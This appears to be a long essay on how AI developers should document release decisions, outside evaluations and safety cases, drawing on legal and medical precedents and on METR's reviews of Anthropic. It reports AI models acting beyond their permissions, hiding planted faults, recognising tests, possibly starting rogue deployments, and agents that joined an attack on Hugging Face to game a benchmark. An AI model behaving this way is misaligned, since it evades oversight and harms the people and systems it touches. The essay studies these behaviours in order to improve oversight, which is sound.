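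*AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, provides the result most directly relevant to the shutdown claim. Its creators trained the models not to confess when asked directly, so an interviewer would tend to get the same denial from one of them as from a sound model. If faulty and sound models are equally likely to pass the interview, a clean result leaves the chance of a fault at 5%, however many times the interviewer repeats the question.

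### Where the comparison with a court fails

Evidence rules depend heavily on an opponent to raise objections. The appeals court in the Google Earth case did not examine whether the software had malfunctioned, because the defendant had not raised the point at trial. At an AI developer, the people who gather the evidence usually work for the same company as those who want to release the model, and nobody has the job of objecting. The executive who decides, in place of a judge, may also have a stake in the result.

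A court can also decide a case on the burden of proof. If the evidence is too weak, the party with the burden loses, and the judge doesn't have to find out what happened. A developer can't rely on such a rule, because withholding, restricting and releasing a model all have consequences, so it has to act on evidence that would be too weak for a trial.

Some of that evidence will be warnings that no court would admit. For example, an employee may hear from an anonymous colleague that the model copied its own files during a test. This would be hearsay from an unidentified source, but it would still give the developer reason to search the logs right away.

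The law treats weak evidence this way before a trial. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and describing how they travelled to Florida to collect the drugs. The letter would have been useless at trial, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not justify a search on its own. But it gave the police details to check. They watched the couple, found that their movements matched much of the letter, and obtained a warrant, which the Court upheld.

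### Weight or exclusion

For a deployment decision, the evidence rules work better as questions about how much weight to give evidence than as grounds for excluding it. An executive can consider a model's answer while asking which checkpoint gave it, what the full exchange was and how often such answers are wrong. Strict exclusion would have removed one of the most useful entries in the evaluator's notes, her hunch that the model treats a missing lock as permission.

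The courts' experience is the best argument against this approach. Furman explains that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 responded partly to judges who had treated its requirements as questions of weight. Juries therefore heard experts whose methods the judges should have examined first. A company could make the same mistake by including every reassuring result in the release memo with a caveat that busy executives skip.

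This objection is convincing for reassurances but much less so for warnings. If executives give a false reassurance too much weight, they may release a dangerous model. If a warning leads to a check and doesn't stop the release by itself, a false one just wastes some time. So a developer should let its executives hear both, but count a reassurance in favour of release only after someone has established where it came from, what it leaves out and why it should predict the model's behaviour.

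Developers could object that most warnings will be false. In the constructed example, 190 of the 230 flagged models were sound, and investigating them all would be expensive. A second test can reduce the number of false warnings. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, a second flag would raise the chance of a fault from 17% to about 46%. Repeating the interview would not achieve this, because the same misleading answer would probably produce the same error twice. Watching what the model does when someone tries to stop it would be a better second test.

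Ignoring every reassurance that lacks a known error rate would also be too strict. Anthropic's judgment that its models could not yet replace its researchers came largely from staff experience, whose error rate nobody knew. Rule 702 allows testimony based on experience, but the witness must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how she applied it to the facts. Staff who have used a model every day can meet that standard if they describe the tasks it failed.

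The model's statement about shutdown can't meet this standard yet. Executives should see it with the full transcript, but it should not count in favour of release until the developer has repeated the interview on the release candidate and compared such promises with what models do. Evaluators should test the exception in the model's answer now, by giving the model a task that would cause harm if left half finished, telling it to stop in the middle, and seeing whether it does.

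## Writing down the decision and the evidence for it

After weighing the evidence, an executive has to write down what she decided and why. Otherwise, even if the developer keeps every transcript and note, nobody can later tell which of them persuaded her. She should record the claim she accepted, the evidence for it, the argument that connects the two, and the doubts that remained. She should also record who made the decision, the alternatives, and what would reverse the decision. Developers seem to find the last item hard, since none of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded included it.

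### Safety cases

A safety case puts the claim, argument and evidence into a fixed structure. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate.

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims and lists the limitations of its argument. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four smaller claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the specific training these models received, and its alignment tests. Anthropic does not go further than "unlikely" in any of the four.

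Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests are less reassuring, and so is some of the experience with earlier models, which went through similar tests. A reader can find this problem quickly because Anthropic numbered its claims.

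A safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. AI developers could easily make the same mistake about a model that their staff have used every day without trouble. One precaution is to ask someone outside the team to write the best case against release.

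In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. It had paused its largest planned run the month before and, as eWeek reported, tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) across its research systems. In a safety case, the company would have to show that such controls work.

A model in training keeps changing, so a safety case for a training run could go out of date within days and would need an expiry point, such as a particular checkpoint or test score. Unlike in a release decision, the company would mainly have to argue that it can contain the model during training, even if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. It would matter a lot who could reject the safety case, because if OpenAI's leaders both commissioned and approved it, they would be judging their own work while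 an expensive training run was on hold.

### The file behind a government decision

US federal agencies must defend many of their decisions in court, and courts have developed rules about the file an agency must be able to produce. These rules don't bind AI developers, but they deal with a similar problem, which is how an outsider can check a decision made by people who know far more about the subject.

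*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan, never carried out, to build a motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law barred the transportation secretary, John Volpe, from funding a road through a public park if there was a feasible and prudent alternative. He approved the route without explaining why he had rejected the alternatives, and the government defended his decision with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused to rely on these statements and sent the case back for the lower court to review the full record Volpe had when he decided. The lower court could also question officials if the record did not explain the decision.

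Under review on the whole record, a developer would have to keep everything the executive had before her, including the evidence against her decision, and a dated list of those materials. She couldn't later give a regulator only the memo that recommended release.

One weakness of the agency rule is that agencies compile their own records, courts usually presume that they have done so properly, and many courts let them leave out internal deliberations. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a lawsuit over a plan to ask about citizenship in the US census, the challengers eventually obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The Supreme Court concluded that the commerce secretary's stated reason, to help enforce voting rights law, seemed contrived. A developer's file should therefore include the internal debate from the start.

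Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency can defend a decision only on the reasons it gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. The commission relied on earlier court rulings that, in the Supreme Court's view, did not support its decision. Its lawyers then offered a better reason, based on the commission's experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider it. The commission took the case back, reached the same result for the new reason, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

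This makes the people responsible for a decision, rather than their lawyers, adopt the reasons for it, although the four years can look wasted. A developer that followed the rule could still use new evidence, as long as it wrote a new, dated decision. But it could not release a model based on an interview and then, after an accident, defend the release with tests it ran later.

Agencies must also disclose some private conversations. In formal proceedings, which resemble trials, a 1976 law bars interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits of a case with the officials deciding it. If they do, the official must put the letter, or a summary of the conversation, on the public record. In 1981 a federal agency was considering whether to strip the air traffic controllers' union of its right to represent them after an illegal strike. While the case was pending, the leader of a teachers'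 union had dinner with one of the agency's members and urged him not to punish the controllers too severely. An appeals court criticised the conversation, but it could conclude that the decision was untainted only because a hearing had established what the two men said.

At an AI developer, the pressure is more likely to come from inside the company, so the rule would have to cover colleagues as well as investors and customers. If the head of product calls the executive to tell her that a rival is about to release a similar model, she should note the call in the file. Readers of the file should know that she heard about the rival's plans, even if the call was proper and the plans were relevant.

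Critics of these rules usually complain that they slow agencies down, since officials can spend years preparing a file for a lawsuit that may never come. Developers often make deployment decisions in days, so a full agency file would be excessive. A list of documents, a page of reasons and a short log of contacts would take a few hours to prepare, and most of the documents already exist.

### Listing every test

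A complete file on one test can still mislead if the developer ran several tests and documented only the best. Researchers have measured this problem unusually clearly in medicine. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials they plan to rely on and how they will measure success, so the FDA knows about trials that never appear in a journal.

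Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals:

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
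| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, were positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials, or 51%, to be positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. They still worked better than a placebo when the researchers included every trial, but the missing trials had made the benefit look larger.

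Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Either way, readers did not see the results. Another 11 trials were published as positive although the FDA considered them negative or questionable, and some of those articles emphasised a different outcome from the one the company had named in advance. A list of tests should therefore include what each test was meant to measure.

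Developers can produce the same bias by testing again. Suppose the model in the hypothetical case has a true rate of unauthorised actions of 2% of runs, twice the limit, and passes if it takes such an action in no more than 2 of 200 test runs. It would pass by luck about 24% of the time. If the developer tested four versions with the same fault, at least one would pass about 66% of the time. A report on only that version would give readers the wrong impression even if every detail were accurate.

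A team can avoid leaving tests out of the record by giving each one a number before its first run and listing every number in the decision entry, including those of tests it abandoned. Engineers also run many small experiments that have nothing to do with release, and a list of thousands would be useless. They can leave these out if they label them exploratory before running them and never cite the results in support of a release.

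### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic addressed many of them by revising its report.

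One of the remaining significant issues was that the model might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A minor issue was that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. METR also thought that all of Anthropic's redactions were justified and that nearly all of them made no difference to METR's assessment.

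The most useful part of the review may have been a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's assessment, each of which METR asked Anthropic to confirm or reject. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning. Such penalties might teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

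METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. It did the same with its May 2026 review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and recommends that readers use the original review. Publishing both is good practice, because a review of only the corrected report would not show what the reviewer had found in the original.

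In the May review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 45% or 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

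The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic still counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

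METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out of its description of the question. METR removed both criticisms from the updated review. It kept a more fundamental one, that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

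METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence appeared after Anthropic had released the model. Under the *Chenery* rule, Anthropic could cite the later evidence in a new decision to keep the model available, but not as its reason for the original release.

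METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but made no redactions.

METR had much more access for the part on automated research, including a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold, which Anthropic reaches when it sees, or expects to see, AI produce two years' normal progress in one year.

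Anthropic wrote in its public report that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. The public statement was therefore true, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

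Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He also defended Anthropic's redactions, which had removed much of the evidence from a separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

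On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going.

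Anthropic had good reason to base its decision on expectations, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind that progress has already happened. In the 2 November version of the prospectus, it admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a decision based on a forecast needs a particularly clear record. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell what would prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic has said that further reports will follow.

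### When a developer withholds a model

A decision not to release a model also needs a record. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The hypothetical case involves the same kind of fault.

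Most of the documents that developers publish accompany a release. California, for example, doesn't require a transparency report when a developer shelves a model. But a shelved model may still pose a risk, because the company's employees may still be using it, possibly with more access to computer systems than a customer would have. The developer should record who can still use the model and for what.

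The company may want to release the model later, or a revised version of it. If it recorded the test, the failure rate and the limit, reviewers could check whether the new version had improved. Without that record, the company could keep testing until a version passed, or quietly raise the limit. The record would also make it harder to present a delay as caution if the real reason was cost or poor performance. Withholding a model can also do harm, for instance by denying a useful tool to people who defend computer networks, so the executive should explain why she withheld the model instead of choosing a limited release.

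### The decision entry in the hypothetical case

The entry below is an invented example that brings together the evidence from the hypothetical case. The executive has read the transcripts of the two excluded runs, the evaluator's notes, and the memo that recommended release.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 20 October. Do not release the candidate. Staff may use it on monitored machines that hold no customer data. |
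| Decided by | The executive responsible for releases |
| Claim | The candidate does not meet our limit of 1 unauthorised action in 100 runs. |
| Tests | Test 1: 200 runs on the release candidate. We started no other test of unauthorised actions. |
| Evidence | 3 unauthorised actions in 200 runs (1.5%). With two runs excluded, 1 in 198 (0.5%). |
| Argument | The limit applies to the observed rate. The excluded runs count, because the model had been told to leave the folder alone and nothing gave it permission to change the file. |
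| Evidence given no weight | The model's promise to stay within its permissions, which it made in 22 of 40 sessions. Its statement about shutdown, which came from an earlier checkpoint. |
| Remaining doubt | The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The model may treat a missing lock as permission, but this rests on 2 of 14 runs. |
| Alternatives | Release on the 198-run result: rejected, because the exclusions were uneven. Release only to customers whose folders we lock: rejected for now, because we have not tested the lock. |
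| Contacts | 19 October: the head of product called to say that a rival plans a release in November. This was not a reason for the decision. |
| Objection accepted | Evaluator, 16 October: "Both runs should count, which gives 3 in 200." |
| Dissent | Team leader, 20 October: "Our product always locks this folder. We are withholding a useful model over a fault that customers would never see." |
| Reply to dissent | The limit also covers instructions that no lock enforces. |
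| What would reverse this | At most 3 unauthorised actions in 1,000 new runs on a fixed checkpoint, under a plan dated before the first run. At least 70 runs must have an unlocked folder. |
| What would end staff use | Any unauthorised action outside the monitored machines |
| File | Transcripts, exclusion log, notes, interviews and release memo. Closes 3 November; keep for 10 years. |

The condition for reversal is stricter than the original limit. Three unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs would put the upper end of the exact 95% interval at about 0.9%, so the executive could be fairly confident the true rate was below 1%. The 70 runs keep the share of unlocked folders the same as in the first test, so the team can't pass by locking them all.

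The dissenter in this entry wanted to release the model, and he may be right. If tests show that the product's lock works, the executive could reconsider a limited release and would already have his argument in writing. If she approved the model in November because the rival had released its own, she would have to give that reason in a new entry.

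## Having outsiders check the record

Everyone who contributed to the decision entry in the hypothetical case works for the developer. An outside evaluator could check whether the file is complete and ask questions that nobody inside had thought of or wanted to ask. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public can't see.

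The check adds much less if the developer selects the evidence. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case gave an evaluator only the 198 transcripts it had counted. She would find 1 unauthorised action, confirm the rate of 0.5%, and never learn that the team had excluded two runs. If she drew 50 transcripts at random from all 200 runs, she would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one of the 3 unauthorised actions, or about 88% if she drew 100. A list of every run the team had started would help even more, because she could see that two were missing from the count.

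### The choices behind an outside check

Developers currently choose their own evaluators, and the evaluators need funding. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC in an interview that also appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, though it has accepted access and tokens (in effect, use of the models) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research* page. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

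Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also have a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. An evaluator with other business to lose has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has a weaker version of the same problem, because its work depends on companies continuing to give it access.

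The parties also have to agree on what the evaluator can examine. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too little. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. The model may also recognise the test. An evaluator who wants to know how a fault arose needs material from training, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards the model received, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo Research calls a study of this material a training-run assessment on its *All Science Papers* page.

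Access to staff also matters because an outside evaluator can search only the records she knows about, and an employee may tell her which others to ask for. In the hypothetical case, a short private interview with the dissenting evaluator would lead an outsider to the excluded runs faster than reading the transcripts would. If the developer chose the interviewees, it could send the team leader instead.

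Finally, the evaluator should state the claim she is testing, as OpenAI also recommends in its guidance on outside evaluations, because different claims need different evidence. For example, she could confirm from the logs that the developer counted the runs fairly and still know little about whether the model would stay within its permissions when handling a customer's files.

### Competing standards

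The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's). More than 100 people have signed it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with one, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
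2. Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Companies can redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding in such cases.
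5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties can stay closed.

The letter cites AEF-1, an existing standard, as an example of suitable terms and names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these conditions, which is a reason to read the letter critically but not to dismiss it.

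Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which evaluators start with a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is now applying this to four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single clear attempt would disprove the third claim, but to confirm it, Apollo would need to know that the monitoring records were nearly complete.

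In October, METR proposed a broader search for misbehaviour, aimed at the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, METR thinks evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR also asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. For incidents, METR calls for transcripts, interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

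An outside evaluator can test the developer's stated claims or search more openly for problems. Testing claims can give a reader a definite answer, but may miss a danger the developer never mentioned. An open search could find that danger, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. A sensible agreement would cover the important claims and reserve some time for the evaluator to look wherever she likes.

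OpenAI's principles leave more to negotiation. OpenAI and the evaluator begin each engagement by agreeing on its scope and the access it requires, and OpenAI says it wants to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. This is flexible, but it gives the evaluator no minimum level of access to insist on.

The research group GovAI recommends that developers start now with outside assessments of their internal monitoring, security controls and model alignment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also calls for continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI's first agreements do not go that far.

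### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has created three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. OpenAI has made separate agreements with four evaluators, including Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

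| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with office space, company hardware and access similar to the risk assessment teams' | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | First tier | Needs approval to publish |
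| Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers without detection | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
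| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's proposal |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and staff | No public results about models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

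Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says these arrangements are meant to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. Anthropic encourages employees to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the team can't ask those colleagues to check a doubtful conclusion.

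The approval rule in the first tier makes SecureBio's eventual review harder to interpret, because if it is favourable, readers won't know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. However, SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after this one. Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to break the forum's first condition, so readers should give Accenture's favourable findings less weight unless it publishes enough evidence for others to check them.

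The project behind METR's November reports on the speed of research at Anthropic was separate from the embedded work and began well before it, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat. For one of the reports, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The project suggests what an evaluator can find when it has months and internal data.

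OpenAI's agreements were received less warmly, mostly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September and the agreements of 16 November cover much less. Apollo's lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all.

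The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Altman had already promised the access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

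OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says evaluators are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Both points have some merit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can receive source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task, which is far more than an outsider gets from a released model. But OpenAI made the pledge before any standard existed, so the lack of one doesn't explain why it promised more than it delivered. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether OpenAI means to go further.

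### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise that was not tied to a particular release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, in May, published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on all four.

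METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Testing one model before its release could hardly have answered this question, because the answer also depends on each company's monitoring and security.

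No company had the right to approve the public report, though each decided which of its non-public information METR could include. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also let any company withdraw, without disclosing the withdrawal, before approving the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth left after seeing an unfavorable draft, much as doctors couldn't tell which antidepressant trials had gone unpublished.

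METR was unusually open about these weaknesses. It wrote that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the silent exit option and its willingness to accept redactions. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between companies, so the report is of limited help for judging which is safest.

The following month, METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. It disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. A reader therefore has to check the terms of each report, because the evaluator's name alone doesn't show how freely it could report.

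xAI was not one of the four companies, but it has given METR access for other work. It also signed the White House Accord, as did Google and Meta, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord's pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator doesn't settle what that outsider can see.

### What transcripts showed after the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn from a full record but could not have learned from the original test score. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, used the records of OpenAI's agents. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

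The transcripts also gave the researchers evidence about motive. Tom's Guide describes the agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. This matters for preventing another attack, because locking up the answer key would not remove the agents' reason to break in. A model can act for reasons it never writes down, so the reasoning in a transcript doesn't prove motive, but it is better evidence than a guess from the outcome.

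OpenAI at first gave the three researchers only two days on site and later invited them back twice. To read all 70,000 messages and files there, each researcher would have had to get through nearly 4,000 a day, so they relied heavily on AI agents. No agent's transcript could show what OpenAI's executives had been told about weak monitoring before the attack.

### Criticisms and replies

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that an employee's access brings an employee's volume of documents, and that the team may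 spend most of its time keeping up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security disagrees and calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

Krell is right that six people can't audit everything, but they don't have to if they can choose what to examine. Thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen test files can reveal a habit of dropping bad runs. The developer also has to keep every file in order if it can't predict which ones the evaluators will open. Having so few evaluators is a bigger problem when they are looking for a rare fault, or when one team has to cover biology, cybersecurity and training.

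A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator it dislikes. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them, so evaluators evidently have some bargaining power. But few organisations can do this work, and each has to weigh pushing for better terms against the risk of getting no access. Transluce's chief executive signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement that seems to fall short of the letter's conditions on access and publication. Accepting may well have been the right choice, because limited findings are better than none, but an organisation with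 legal powers would not have had to make that choice.

Access can also impress readers more than it should, since an evaluator with inside access can still run a weak test. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states this objection. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators should record their own work to the same standards they apply to the developer.

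### How to recognise a real check

A reader who has only the published report can look for these signs:

- The evaluator names the claim it tested and the result that would have contradicted it.
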